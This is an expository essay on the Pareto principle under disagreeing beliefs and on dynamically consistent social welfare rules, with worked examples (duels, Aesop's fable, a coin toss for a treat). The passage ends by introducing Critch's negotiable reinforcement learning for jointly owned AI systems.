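In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) blames the Pareto principle. He imagines a poor, traditional country separated by a river from a richer, fast-changing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for a bridge if the inhabitants want one. Some of them want it because they expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and people that a way of life they consider backward will disappear. The rest love the old way of life, and they want the bridge because they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses. Everyone favours the bridge, but the two groups can't both be right about what it will do.

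Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity. He argues that whoever ranks the options for the group needs a reason to rank one above another, and that a preference alone isn't a reason. The people's own reasons could provide one, but here they contradict each other. The agreement therefore counts neither for nor against the bridge.

The best-known case of spurious unanimity is the duel described by Gilboa and colleagues. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight, and either can still back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. At exactly 85 per cent, each man's expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10, which is higher than the 0 he assigns to no duel, so both want to fight.

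If both men assigned the same probability p to the first man winning, he would expect 6p − 5 and his opponent 1 − 6p. These add up to −4 for every p, because one man gains 1 and the other loses 5 whoever wins. The first man would want to fight only if p were above 5/6, and the second only if p were below 1/6, so they would never both want to fight. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, put the loss at two units instead of four, which is the total when each man has a weight of a half.

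Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't cite the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that it should forbid the duel. But the duel is an unusually favourable example for critics of the Pareto principle, because an observer can see that it is a loss overall without knowing who is the better shot. Someone deciding about the bridge, by contrast, has to predict what the neighbour's businesses will do.

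### Unanimity where people agree on the chances

Gilboa and colleagues propose applying the Pareto principle only where beliefs don't conflict. They call an option a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its outcomes. Their restricted Pareto condition says that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. The duel isn't a lottery, because the men disagree about who will probably win.

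They assume that society and each individual maximise expected utility, and that one can divide events as finely as one likes. The restricted condition then holds exactly when, for every event E and outcome x,

P₀(E) = c₁P₁(E) + … + cₙPₙ(E)

u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

where P₀ and u₀ are society's probability and utility, and the belief weights c₁ to cₙ add up to 1. Society's beliefs are thus a linear average of individual beliefs, and its utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The two sets of weights are separate, so Priya could count for most of the group's beliefs and very little of its utility.

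Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities determines what society believes about disputed events. The proof begins with an event to which everyone gives a probability of one half. Everyone is indifferent between getting x if it happens and y if it doesn't, and getting y if it happens and x if it doesn't. Under the condition, society must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half.

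Suppose Priya gives each of two disputed events, E and F, a probability of 0.8, and Marek gives each 0.2. Because events are finely divisible, there is a third event whose probability, for each person and for society, is halfway between the probability of E and the probability that F does not happen. For both Priya and Marek, those two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 in some order, so both give the third event a probability of one half. Society must do the same, which is possible only if it considers E and F equally likely. Society's probability for an event therefore depends only on the individuals' probabilities for it, and a similar argument with other mixtures shows that this dependence is linear.

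With equal belief weights, Priya and Marek's group gives the repair a probability of 0.5. If their utilities also count equally, the group is indifferent between the matched and crossed plans, although Priya and Marek both prefer the matched one. With weights of one half each, the duel is worth −2 to society, and no duel is worth 0.

As in Harsanyi's theorem, a condition about indifference alone doesn't guarantee positive weights, and here it doesn't exclude a dictator either. Gilboa and colleagues mention that further conditions can make all the weights positive.

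A more serious objection concerns private information. In an example adapted from Mongin and Pivato, a broken machine has exactly one fault. Priya and Marek agree that the probability is 0.49 that it is in the disk, 0.02 that it is in the memory and 0.49 that it is in the power supply. Without sharing their results, Priya then tests the power supply and Marek tests the disk, and each finds that the part works. They can buy a kit that repairs the disk and the power supply, or one that repairs the memory. Each now gives the first kit a 96 per cent chance of success, Priya because she suspects the disk and Marek because he suspects the power supply. They agree about the chance of success and its value, so by the restricted principle the group should buy that kit. But their tests together prove that the fault is in the memory, which that kit does not repair.

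Mongin had raised this difficulty in 1997 against his own proposal to respect unanimity only when people agree on both probabilities and utilities. In Mongin's version, two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and few white ones, and put it back. Each sees only their own ball. Each would say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd only after drawing a white ball. So if both say it, an observer should conclude that the total is two, and therefore even. If the two people hear each other's answers, they can work this out too, and the objection no longer applies.

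So the restricted principle is safer when people have already told each other what they know. Pivato and Tchouante point out that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply it could already combine their private information. In the machine example, Priya's probability of zero for the power supply shows that she has ruled it out. Linear averages also cause problems when everyone receives the same new evidence, which work from 2019 on addresses.

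### Whether such agreement deserves respect

A common argument against respecting spurious unanimity is that people have authority over their own values but not over the facts. Priya can be wrong about the repair in a way that she can't be wrong about how much she wants a night on the machine. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, apply the same distinction to trade. Two people who swap goods because their tastes differ can both be better off, but if they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one may be mistaken.

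Mongin's argument also covers cases without any uncertainty. In a second version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics want the first effect and dislike the second, while the sentimentalists have the opposite preferences. Both groups support the bridge on balance, and Mongin again denies that their agreement settles anything. This seems harder to accept, because nobody is mistaken about the facts and people often compromise by supporting a package for different parts of it.

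Ceron and Vergopoulos object that overriding people's beliefs is paternalistic and conflicts with the reason for modelling people as Bayesians, which is that they can assess evidence and run their lives accordingly. In their example, a father can afford either a three-year degree for each of his two children or an eight-year course of study, up to a doctorate, for one of them. If he chooses the doctorate, it goes to the child who does better in the next school test. Welfare is measured in years at university, and each child thinks they have only a one in three chance of doing better. Each therefore expects 8/3, or about 2.7, years from the doctorate plan and prefers the certain three years. The doctorate plan gives 8 years in total and the two degrees give 6, so a utilitarian observer would overrule both children.

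Many readers will side with the children, but their reason may be equality rather than the children's beliefs. The doctorate plan leaves one child with nothing, and someone who cares about equality could object to that even if both children thought the test was a fair contest and wanted to take the chance. The example is therefore weaker evidence for respecting mistaken or incompatible beliefs than it appears.

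Another argument for the ex ante principle is that it is hard to say what counts as an outcome. Critics who reject unanimity about prospects usually accept it about final results. But "Priya gets the night" is a final result only if we stop there. Her run may crash, and people may disagree about how likely that is. Mongin and Pivato report an argument by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse that an observer who keeps describing outcomes in more detail may keep switching between two options, whereas the ex ante principle gives a definite answer throughout. This is a problem for a rule that respects unanimity only about outcomes, though a designer could fix one level of description in advance and defend that choice.

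Two compromises avoid fully taking either side. No-Betting-Pareto, proposed by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, requires a unanimous preference and some probability that would lead everyone to that preference if they all shared it. The duel fails this test because no p is both above 5/6 and below 1/6. The children's preference for two degrees also fails, because each child would need a chance below 3/8 of winning the doctorate, and their chances can't both be that low.

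The test allows some agreements between people with conflicting beliefs. Mongin and Pivato describe a prospect that gives A a utility of 20 and B −10 in one state, and the reverse in the other. The alternative gives both of them 0. Each assigns a probability of 0.6 to the state that favours them, so each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Their reasons conflict just as the duellists' do, and Mongin and Pivato doubt that the Pareto principle should apply. The prospect still passes the test, because each would expect 5 if both thought the states equally likely. The total is also +10 in either state, so an observer who counts them equally faces no risk of a loss.

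Ceron and Vergopoulos instead give some weight to both sides of the dispute. Their rule ranks a prospect by

γ × (weighted sum of people's own expected utilities) + (1 − γ) × (society's expected utility)

where γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower γ makes the rule more paternalistic. Society must prefer an option only if everyone prefers it and its outcome is also better in every state by society's own ranking. Setting each person's weight to a half shows how the rule works. It forbids the duel if γ is below about 0.95, since 0.10γ − 2(1 − γ) is then negative. It pays for two degrees if γ is above 0.75. A society with a γ of 0.8 can thus stop the duel and still let the children have their way. But the full Pareto principle requires γ = 1 and full statewise dominance requires γ = 0, unless people essentially share a prior, so the rule measures the conflict without removing it.

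### When people are unsure of their own probabilities

The theorems so far assume that each person has an exact probability for every event. Vaguer beliefs can leave more room for agreement, but only if they overlap. In Truman Bewley's model, a person has a set of probabilities and ranks one prospect above another only if it is better at every probability in the set. Priya might accept anything from 0.5 to 0.9 for the repair, and Marek anything from 0.1 to 0.6. A 2016 theorem by Eric Danan and three colleagues shows that under the Pareto principle, the group's set must lie inside the overlap of the sets of everyone with a positive weight, here 0.5 to 0.6. If there is no overlap, somebody's weight must be zero.

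Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that overlap isn't enough once people find some probabilities more plausible than others. In his model, each person has a function c that is zero for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones. A person ranks f at least as high as g if, for every probability p,

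expected utility of f under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p

so a comparison that goes the wrong way at an implausible p matters less. Nakamura assumes that for each person there is a pair of outcomes that only they care about. The Pareto principle then implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and that the group's c(p) is at least as large as each person's c(p) times that person's weight. The group's function has to be zero somewhere, and at that point the function of everyone with a positive weight must be zero too. If Priya finds 0.60 the single most plausible value and Marek finds 0.59, no such point exists, and the group must ignore at least one of them, however tolerant both are of nearby values.

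When beliefs are vague, people can also agree in a way that the ordinary Pareto principle doesn't cover. Priya may think f is worse than g while Marek can't decide, or neither may be able to decide. In both cases, nobody thinks f is at least as good as g, and a principle called Pareto* requires that the group not think so either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that this principle leads to a severe impossibility even when everyone has the same set of probabilities.

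In one example, Priya and Marek both accept any probability from 0.3 to 0.7 that the repair worked. Compared with g, option f gives Priya 3 more units of utility if the repair worked and 2 fewer if it failed. It gives Marek 2 fewer if the repair worked and 3 more if it failed. Priya expects to lose 0.5 by choosing f at a probability of 0.3, and Marek expects the same loss at 0.7, so neither judges f to be at least as good as g. But their total utility is 1 higher under f in both states. A group that gives their utilities equal weight must therefore prefer f whatever it believes about the repair, which violates Pareto*.

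The same principle is easier to satisfy when the probabilities are known and people are unsure only of their tastes. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, let each person have a set of utility functions and rank two lotteries only when all of these functions agree. They assume there is one pair of outcomes that every function ranks the same way. Pareto* then holds exactly when, for every way of picking one utility function from each person, the group's set contains a weighted sum of the functions picked. They also study a weaker condition, Non-Reversal, which says that if everyone strictly prefers lottery l to lottery l′, the group must not rank l′ at least as high as l. Under a mild technical restriction on the utility functions, Non-Reversal holds if the group's set contains such a sum for at least one way of picking.

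## 2011 to 2016: what consistent updating does to equal treatment

Equal treatment today can conflict with a plan made yesterday, even among people who agree on every probability. This happened to Priya, Marek and Lena, who started with a common prior. Between 2011 and 2016, economists worked out how general the conflict is. Some of their results show that the passage of time is enough to cause it, even without uncertainty.

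### Groups that ignore their past

*The aggregation of preferences* (Zuber, 2011) shows that a social welfare function that respects the Pareto principle can be both time consistent and history independent only if each person's utility is additive and the function is a linear combination of these utilities. Additive utility means that the value of a whole life is the sum of separate values for each period. Hammond had already derived a weighted sum of utilities using decision trees, but Zuber's result also covers sequences of outcomes that involve no chance.

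This theorem restricts individuals as well as the group because the history in it consists of outcomes. A group that ignores past outcomes can't know whether someone who needs only one finished run still needs the machine. Zuber thinks real preferences are unlikely to satisfy his conditions.

A ranking is stationary if it orders two sequences of outcomes the same way when both start a day later, after an identical first day. He adds that the group's ranking can be stationary only if everyone also has the same constant discount rate.

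Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, illustrate the difficulty with a couple who share everything they consume. To compare tomorrow's utility with today's, Constantine multiplies it by a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience by one of 0.8. They add up their utilities to choose between 10 units each today and 15 units each tomorrow. Today's option is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and tomorrow's is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options start a day later, the totals are 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they prefer to wait. When the next day comes and they add up their utilities again, they will want the 10 immediately.

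Each of them is consistent alone, but together they look impatient about today and patient about the future, a pattern economists call present bias. This happens because Patience's discount factor dominates the sum at longer delays. In a large population with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum multiplies utility t periods away by 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbolic discounting that psychologists have often attributed to individuals.

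Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem isn't limited to adding up utilities. If people's discount factors differ, any smooth collective utility function that respects unanimity and is time consistent must be dictatorial. The published article, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), also finds that non-dictatorial voting methods produce intransitive decisions. Their theorem assumes that everyone shares a common stream of consumption, whereas Zuber's lets each person have their own. The problem therefore arises even when the group has only one thing to decide about.

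Jackson and Yariv's conclusion is less damaging than it sounds because of how they define time consistency. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) distinguishes time consistency, meaning keeping to a plan, from stationarity and time invariance. Under time invariance, the group ranks future sequences the same way whatever the date. Any two of these three properties imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's definition combines stationarity with time invariance, so their theorem does not rule out a group that keeps to its plans but changes its weights.

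For a sum of discounted utilities, Millner and Heal show that person i's weight after t periods must be proportional to

wᵢ × (βᵢ)ᵗ

where wᵢ is the starting weight and βᵢ the discount factor. Hayashi has the same formula. After one day, Constantine's weight is 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38, and Patience's is about 0.62. Ten units now are then worth 10, and 15 units tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.8), or about 10.3. The couple waits, as planned.

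But after ten days Constantine's weight is below 1 per cent, even though he cares about the next day as much as he did at the start. One defence is that the couple still gives equal weight to both lifetime utilities, each discounted back to the first day. Millner and Heal prove that this description produces the same choices as the one with changing weights. Constantine might object that he never agreed to treat the first day as special.

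The distinction also affects how to read experiments. Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose payments for other people who had different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent by the experimenters' definition. Millner and Heal object that every choice was a one-off. For example, planners chose between 105 now and 160 one period later, and then between the same amounts with both delayed by another period. To test consistency, experimenters would have to carry out the first part of a plan and then ask the planner whether to continue. The experiment is good evidence against stationarity, but it can't show whether people would abandon their plans.

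### The ant and the grasshopper

Hayashi doubts that a group should ignore its past, and begins with Aesop's fable. Ant and Grasshopper each have two units of food in summer and can store any of it. Ant eats one unit and saves the other, while Grasshopper eats both, so only one unit is left in winter. In the ancient version, Ant keeps it and tells the starving Grasshopper to dance. In Disney's version, the ants take Grasshopper in and feed him, which Hayashi represents as an equal split of the remaining unit.

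The equal split seems fair to someone who looks only at winter. But a consistent evaluator who supports it in winter must already have supported it in summer, when it meant giving Ant 1 unit in summer and 0.5 in winter, and Grasshopper 2 in summer and 0.5 in winter. That allocation is hard to call fair, since Ant gets less than Grasshopper in summer and no more in winter.

Leaving the food with Ant avoids that problem but is hard to justify without mentioning summer. The claim that Ant cares more about eating in winter can only mean that Ant would give up more summer food to do so than Grasshopper would. The argument that a split would be unequal over both seasons refers to the past even more directly.

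According to Hayashi, it is not enough to say that everyone agreed to the plan, just as it is not enough for Machina's mother to base a refusal only on her earlier judgment. He compares keeping the plan to repaying a debt. People usually repay to avoid punishment or to be able to borrow again, but he wants a reason based on welfare that still holds when the payment is due. A court deciding on compensation needs such a reason. It has to consider what happened and what could have happened, and reach its own judgment instead of merely enforcing an old one.

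### Which conditions survive updating

Hayashi's solution is to separate the form of a judgment from its weights. The weights may depend on history, but any condition that the group's ranking satisfies at the start should also hold for its later rankings. He therefore tests conditions one at a time. A condition survives updating if, whenever today's ranking satisfies it, so does every later ranking that is dynamically consistent with today's.

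Anonymity from here on fails this test. Hayashi shows this with the maximin rule, which ranks distributions by the utility of the worst-off person. At the start the rule is anonymous, because swapping names doesn't change the lowest utility. Suppose Priya then receives 1 and Marek 0, one more unit is available, and there is no discounting. If Marek gets the unit, the totals are (1, 1) and the minimum is 1. If Priya gets it, the totals are (2, 0) and the minimum is 0. A consistent group must therefore prefer to give it to Marek, but anonymity from here on requires a tie, because the two options differ only in who gets the unit.

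Maximin also loses a property called homogeneity, under which multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose Priya again starts with 1 and Marek with 0. Maximin ranks future utilities of (1.5, 1.5) above (0, 2), because the minimum totals are 1.5 and 1. If all the future utilities are divided by ten, the minimum totals become 0.15 and 0.2, and the ranking reverses. This happens because the past utilities stay the same, so they are now larger relative to the future ones.

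Six other conditions do survive. Hayashi assumes that utilities are on a common scale, and he applies the conditions to the group's ranking of people's expected utilities:

- Order requires the ranking to be complete and transitive.
- The Pareto condition is the Pareto principle, with both its strict half and its indifference half.
- Continuity excludes sudden jumps in the ranking.
- Inequality aversion says that if two distributions are equally good, any average of the two is at least as good as either.
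- Separability says that when some people get the same from both options, the size of that amount doesn't affect the comparison.
- Shift covariance says that adding the same amount to everyone's expected utility doesn't affect any comparison.

The last condition still holds when people share a prior. If an event with probability 0.5 has occurred, adding 2 to everyone's remaining utility is equivalent to adding 1 to everyone's expected utility at the start. This addition doesn't change the initial ranking, so it can't change a consistent later ranking either.

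Shift covariance also needs the most defence of the conditions, because it prevents the group's attitude to inequality from depending on how well off people are. The product rule, which Epstein and Segal's theory allows, violates it. That rule ranks utilities of (4, 1) and (2, 2) equally, since both products are 4, but if everyone gains 10, the products are 154 and 144 and the unequal distribution ranks higher. Anyone who thinks that inequality matters most among the badly off has a reason to prefer the product rule. They can also keep consistent updating, since updating a quadratic rule such as the product yields another quadratic rule, as Epstein and Segal had argued.

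### Two classes of rule

For three or more people, Hayashi proves that only two kinds of rule satisfy all six conditions. One is the additive rule. The other, the exponential rule, ranks distributions by

W = −[a₁ exp(−λU₁) + … + aₙ exp(−λUₙ)]

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The weights aᵢ are positive and add up to 1, and Uᵢ is person i's expected utility. All scores are negative, and the score closest to zero is the best. The positive number λ measures aversion to inequality. With equal weights and λ = 2, a small gain for one person counts about 7.4 times as much as the same gain for someone who already expects one unit more.

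The proof first applies a theorem of Gérard Debreu to show that order, continuity and separability together imply that the group adds up some function of each person's expected utility. It then uses shift covariance to restrict these functions. The ranking must stay the same if everyone gains the same amount, so each function's new values must be a rescaled version of its old ones. The only increasing functions that have this property and are consistent with inequality aversion are straight lines and exponentials.

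The result requires at least three people, a condition Hayashi describes as technical. With only two, separability adds nothing to the Pareto condition, because if two options give one person the same amount, they differ only for the other, and Pareto already settles the comparison. For example, a rule that takes the total utility of two people and subtracts half the gap between them satisfies all six conditions but is neither additive nor exponential.

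### Deriving the new weights

Suppose the group has a plan and then learns that an event E has occurred. Before that, person i's expected utility was

Uᵢ = p(E) × Uᵢ(E) + p(not E) × Uᵢ(not E)

where p is the common prior and Uᵢ(E) is what person i expects if E occurs. Putting this into the exponential rule splits each term into a product:

aᵢ exp(−λUᵢ) = aᵢ exp(−λ p(not E) Uᵢ(not E)) × exp(−λ p(E) Uᵢ(E))

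The group can now affect only Uᵢ(E). Everything before the multiplication sign is a fixed number for each person, and it plays the role of a new welfare weight. In the last factor, λp(E) has taken the place of λ. Dividing all the new weights by their sum makes them add up to 1 again without changing the ranking. The updating rule is therefore

new aᵢ is proportional to aᵢ exp(−λ p(not E) Uᵢ(not E))

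new λ = λ p(E)

The more someone would have had if E had not occurred, the less weight they have now. Under the additive rule, the branch where E does not occur adds the same constant to the score of every remaining option, so the weights do not change. Hayashi concludes that within these two classes, a consistent rule can ignore what might have happened only if it is additive.

The version for the passage of time works the same way. Past utilities, discounted back to the start, replace the foregone ones, and after t periods λ becomes λβᵗ, where β is the discount factor everyone shares. If people have different discount factors, a single λ no longer works, because it would have to shrink at different rates for different people. Hayashi then needs a weaker form of shift covariance and a separate λ for each person.

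The rule favours the fable's ancient ending, at least if utility is the amount eaten. With λ = 1, equal starting weights and no discounting, Ant's weight after summer is proportional to exp(−1) and Grasshopper's to exp(−2), which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Leaving the unit with Ant scores −0.54, which is higher than the −0.61 for splitting it. A stronger aversion to inequality wouldn't help Grasshopper, since he has eaten more.

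Accounting for Grasshopper's hunger might change the result. If a winter without food has a utility of −3 because he starves, leaving the unit with Ant scores −5.67, while the split still scores −0.61, so the rule favors the split. The rule compensates for past utility only to a limited extent, and a severe enough loss in winter outweighs a pleasant summer. The fable's ending therefore depends as much on the assumption that utility equals food as on the updating rule.

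### The mother's treat in numbers

In Machina's example, a mother tosses a coin for a treat, Abigail wins, and Benjamin demands another toss. Two people are enough to illustrate the updating rule, though Hayashi's characterisation assumes at least three. Here the treat is worth 1 to the child who gets it and 0 to the other, the starting weights are equal, and λ = 2.

If Benjamin had won, he would have had 1 and Abigail 0. The probability of that was one half, so his weight is now proportional to 0.5 × exp(−2 × 0.5 × 1), or 0.184, and hers to 0.5 × exp(0), or 0.5. Dividing by their sum of 0.684 gives Abigail a weight of 0.73 and Benjamin 0.27. The new λ is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The options now score as follows:

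| After Abigail wins | Abigail's overall chance | Benjamin's overall chance | Score before the toss | Score now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give her the treat | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.368 | −0.538 |
| Toss again | 1/4 | 3/4 | −0.415 | −0.607 |
| Give it to Benjamin | 0 | 1 | −0.568 | −0.830 |

The mother gives the treat to Abigail. Each current score is the earlier one divided by 0.684, so the order can't change. If the mother had instead kept equal weights and only lowered λ to 1, giving Abigail the treat would have scored −0.684 and another toss −0.607, so she would have tossed again and given Benjamin his second chance.

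The mother's refusal depends on how good Benjamin's first chance was. Suppose the coin was biased and Abigail had a 0.8 chance of winning. After she wins, the weights are about 0.60 and 0.40, and λ is 1.6. The best option is then a second draw in which Abigail's chance is 5/8, because 0.8 × 5/8 makes her overall chance one half. Benjamin has a legitimate complaint in this case, and the mother can use the rule to work out how much of a chance she still owes him.

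Whether the mother should refuse Benjamin a second toss also depends on what she would have done if he had won. The calculation assumes that he would have kept the treat. If she would instead have given in to Abigail and tossed again, each child had an expected utility of 0.5 on the branch that didn't happen. Their weights are then still equal, and she should toss again for Benjamin too instead of telling him "You had your chance!"

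A drawback of the fall in λ is that the group may choose very unequal outcomes in unlikely events. Suppose a group with λ = 2 and equal weights plans for an emergency that has a probability of 0.001, and two people fare equally well if it doesn't happen. In the emergency, the group can produce utilities of (10, 0) or (5, 4.9). By then λ has fallen to 0.002, so the rule is almost the same as maximizing the sum, and the group chooses (10, 0). If it had faced the same choice on the first day, it would have chosen (5, 4.9). The two choices are consistent because an unlikely emergency contributes very little to anyone's expected utility. But the person left with nothing may still object, and someone who cares about how unequal people actually end up will want a rule that considers more than expected utilities.

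The research group has three members, so Hayashi's theorem applies to it in full. With λ = 2 and equal weights, the exponential rule prefers rotation to retry (the plan that gives Priya a second turn after a crash), as the equality-minded evaluator did. Suppose Priya's run crashes. It had a 0.6 probability of finishing, and if it had finished, she would have had 1, while Marek and Lena would each have expected 0.75 from their own nights. The new weights are 0.27 for Priya and 0.365 for each of the others, and λ falls to 0.8. Giving Marek the second night scores −0.811, which is higher than the −0.835 for giving it to Priya. The evaluator can therefore keep to rotation after the crash, because Priya has already had the better chance.

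### What remains of anonymity

Priya's lower weight after the crash violates anonymity from here on. Under the exponential rule, equal starting weights stay equal only while everyone's past and foregone utilities are equal, and the group can't rely on that. The rule violates anonymity at once if the starting weights are unequal. So within Hayashi's two classes and with a common prior, the equal-weight sum is the only rule that satisfies anonymity from here on at every stage. If utilities arrive over time, people must also share a discount factor, as Constantine's shrinking weight shows.

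Rules outside the two classes face the same problem. Anonymity from here on requires a tie between Priya and Marek after a crash, so a consistent group must also have been indifferent between rotation and retry at the start, even though retry moves 0.15 of expected utility from Marek to Priya. Varying the stakes and probabilities produces such a pair of plans for a transfer of any size between any two people. The group must therefore be indifferent to every transfer of expected utility, so only the total can matter. This argument requires a complete and transitive ranking, a common prior and the Pareto condition, but not separability or shift covariance.

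An evaluator who cares about equality therefore can't have both dynamic consistency and anonymity over what happens from now on. Anonymity over whole histories is much easier to keep. If the starting weights are equal, the exponential rule ranks whole histories without regard to names. If Benjamin had won the toss, he would have had the weight of 0.73 and his mother would have given him the treat. Swapping the children's pasts, missed chances and prospects together swaps the decision.

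The unequal weights are only a way of carrying the record forward, though they might still look like favouritism. The mother would make the same choices if she went back to equal weights and λ = 2 and scored each option by the children's overall chances, as in the table's fourth column. Hayashi's demand that a good condition hold at every stage, not only the first, is also less of a problem for anonymity than it seems. The version of anonymity that covers whole records still holds after one unequal night, although the version that ignores the past fails.

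The stricter reading, anonymity from here on, follows from anonymity over whole histories together with history independence. If a rule satisfies both, swapping names throughout the records doesn't affect its ranking, and neither does then restoring the original past, so swapping names in the future alone can't affect it either. History independence is the claim that people's past is irrelevant, and anyone who rejects it can still be completely impartial between people without accepting the stricter reading. Anonymity over whole histories is therefore the better formal version of impartiality for a fixed group.

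A case from Millner and Heal supports this conclusion. Ada and Bertha, identical twins with equal wealth, inherit a fortune, and a planner divides it equally between them. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved much of hers. A planner who looks only at the future gives some of Bertha's money to Ada to make them equal again. Most people would find this unfair to Bertha, and if the twins expected it, both would have a reason to spend quickly.

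Some institutions ignore the past on purpose. A doctor in an emergency department, for example, treats the patient in greatest need without asking who has had the happier life. This supports anonymity from here on less than it appears to, because a doctor who gives priority to the worse off isn't maximising an equal-weight sum. The doctor may also have practical reasons for ignoring the past, since patients' histories are private and nobody has time to compare them.

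Similar reasons could apply to any system that uses the exponential rule. The system needs a record of what each person has received and of what they would have received on branches that never happened, and nobody can check the second part by looking at results. Like Epstein and Segal's rule, it also needs a starting date. The day of the bequest is an obvious choice for the twins, but if the research group begins a new record after the first night, Priya and Marek have equal weights again and her turn on the machine no longer counts.

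## 2016 to 2018: a machine whose owners hold different beliefs

The additive rule needs no record of the past when people share a prior, because its weights never change. But if they start with different priors, each person's weight has to change with the evidence, rising if they predicted it better than the others did.

### Weights that depend on predictions

Suppose the research group is trying out a new driver on its machine, and Priya and Marek both want tomorrow night's run. The new driver suits Marek's jobs, so if it works, the run will be worth 2 to him and 1 to Priya. If it fails, the group will go back to the old driver, and the run will be worth 2 to Priya and 1 to Marek. Priya gives the driver a 0.9 probability of working, and Marek gives it 0.3. The group adds their expected utilities with equal weights, and calculates each one from that person's own probabilities, as the Pareto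 principle requires.

Let E be the event that the driver works. As in the derivation for a common prior, person i's expected utility splits into a part for E and a part for not E, but the probabilities now come from person i's own prior, pᵢ. Once E has occurred, the group can affect only the first part, which adds aᵢpᵢ(E) × Uᵢ(E) to its score. A dynamically consistent group must therefore update its weights by the rule

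new aᵢ is proportional to aᵢ pᵢ(E)

If the driver works, Priya's weight is proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Marek's to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Giving her the run scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, and giving it to him scores 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so she gets it. If the driver fails, the weights are 0.125 and 0.875. Giving her the run then scores 0.25, and giving it to him scores 0.875, so he gets it.

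A group that went back to equal weights in the morning would do the opposite. It would give the run to whoever could use it best, which is Marek if the driver works and Priya if it fails. From the start, the four possible plans look like this:

| Plan | If the driver works | If it fails | Priya expects | Marek expects | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting weights | Priya gets 1 | Marek gets 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
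| Equal weights again | Marek gets 2 | Priya gets 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Always Marek | Marek gets 2 | Marek gets 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Always Priya | Priya gets 1 | Priya gets 2 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Both of them prefer the plan with shifting weights to the plan that resets the weights. If they know in advance that the group will reset the weights, both expect to do worse.

Hayashi proves that an additive rule is dynamically consistent under different priors only if its weights move in this way. But in both the 2011 draft and the published article, he also states a proposition that the weights must stay at their starting values when priors differ. This can't be right as printed, because in the example, constant weights would rank Marek's run above Priya's after the driver works, while the plan ranked first at the start gives her the run. The article contains no proof of the proposition, and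 he derives the shifting weights line by line in its appendix.

The additive rule still ignores what people would have received if the driver had failed, but it can't ignore which event occurred or what people used to believe about it. Hayashi shows that when priors differ, no dynamically consistent rule in his classes can ignore both. The group needs to remember very little, though, because each person's current weight contains everything relevant about their past predictions.

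Different priors also affect inequality-averse rules. Adding 1 to everyone's utility after E adds 0.9 to Priya's expected utility at the start and only 0.3 to Marek's, so updating doesn't preserve shift covariance. As with different discount factors, Hayashi weakens the condition so that the added amounts can differ between people in some fixed proportion. Each person then has a separate λ in the exponential rule, which is multiplied by that person's own pᵢ(E) after E. If Priya and Marek start with the same weight and the same λ, and their overall expected utilities are equal, a small gain for her after E counts three times as much as the same gain for him, so the rule still favors the person who predicted better despite its aversion to inequality.

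### A robot that divides a cake

Hayashi was writing about governments and courts. The same rule appears in a paper about AI, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017). Critch considers two parties who could build or buy one machine together, such as a couple with a domestic robot or two nations with a very powerful AI system. If they can't agree on how the machine will treat their interests, they may each build their own. For the nations, that could mean an arms race that leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. Critch therefore wanted to make joint ownership easier to negotiate.

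In his model, the owners choose a policy before they switch the machine on. A policy specifies what the machine does after every possible sequence of observations and actions. Each owner has a utility function and a model of the world, which gives the probability of each initial state, of each change of state after an action, and of each observation in a given state. The owners can disagree about all these probabilities, but everyone knows what everyone else believes. They want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning one that nobody can improve for one owner without making it worse for another.

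The main theorem describes every such policy. There must be starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, at each step, the machine chooses the action that maximizes

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂[U₂]

Here P₁ is the probability that the first owner's model assigned to what the machine has observed, taking the machine's own actions as fixed. E₁[U₁] is that owner's expected utility from now on, under the same model. After a single observation, this is Hayashi's updating rule for additive weights.

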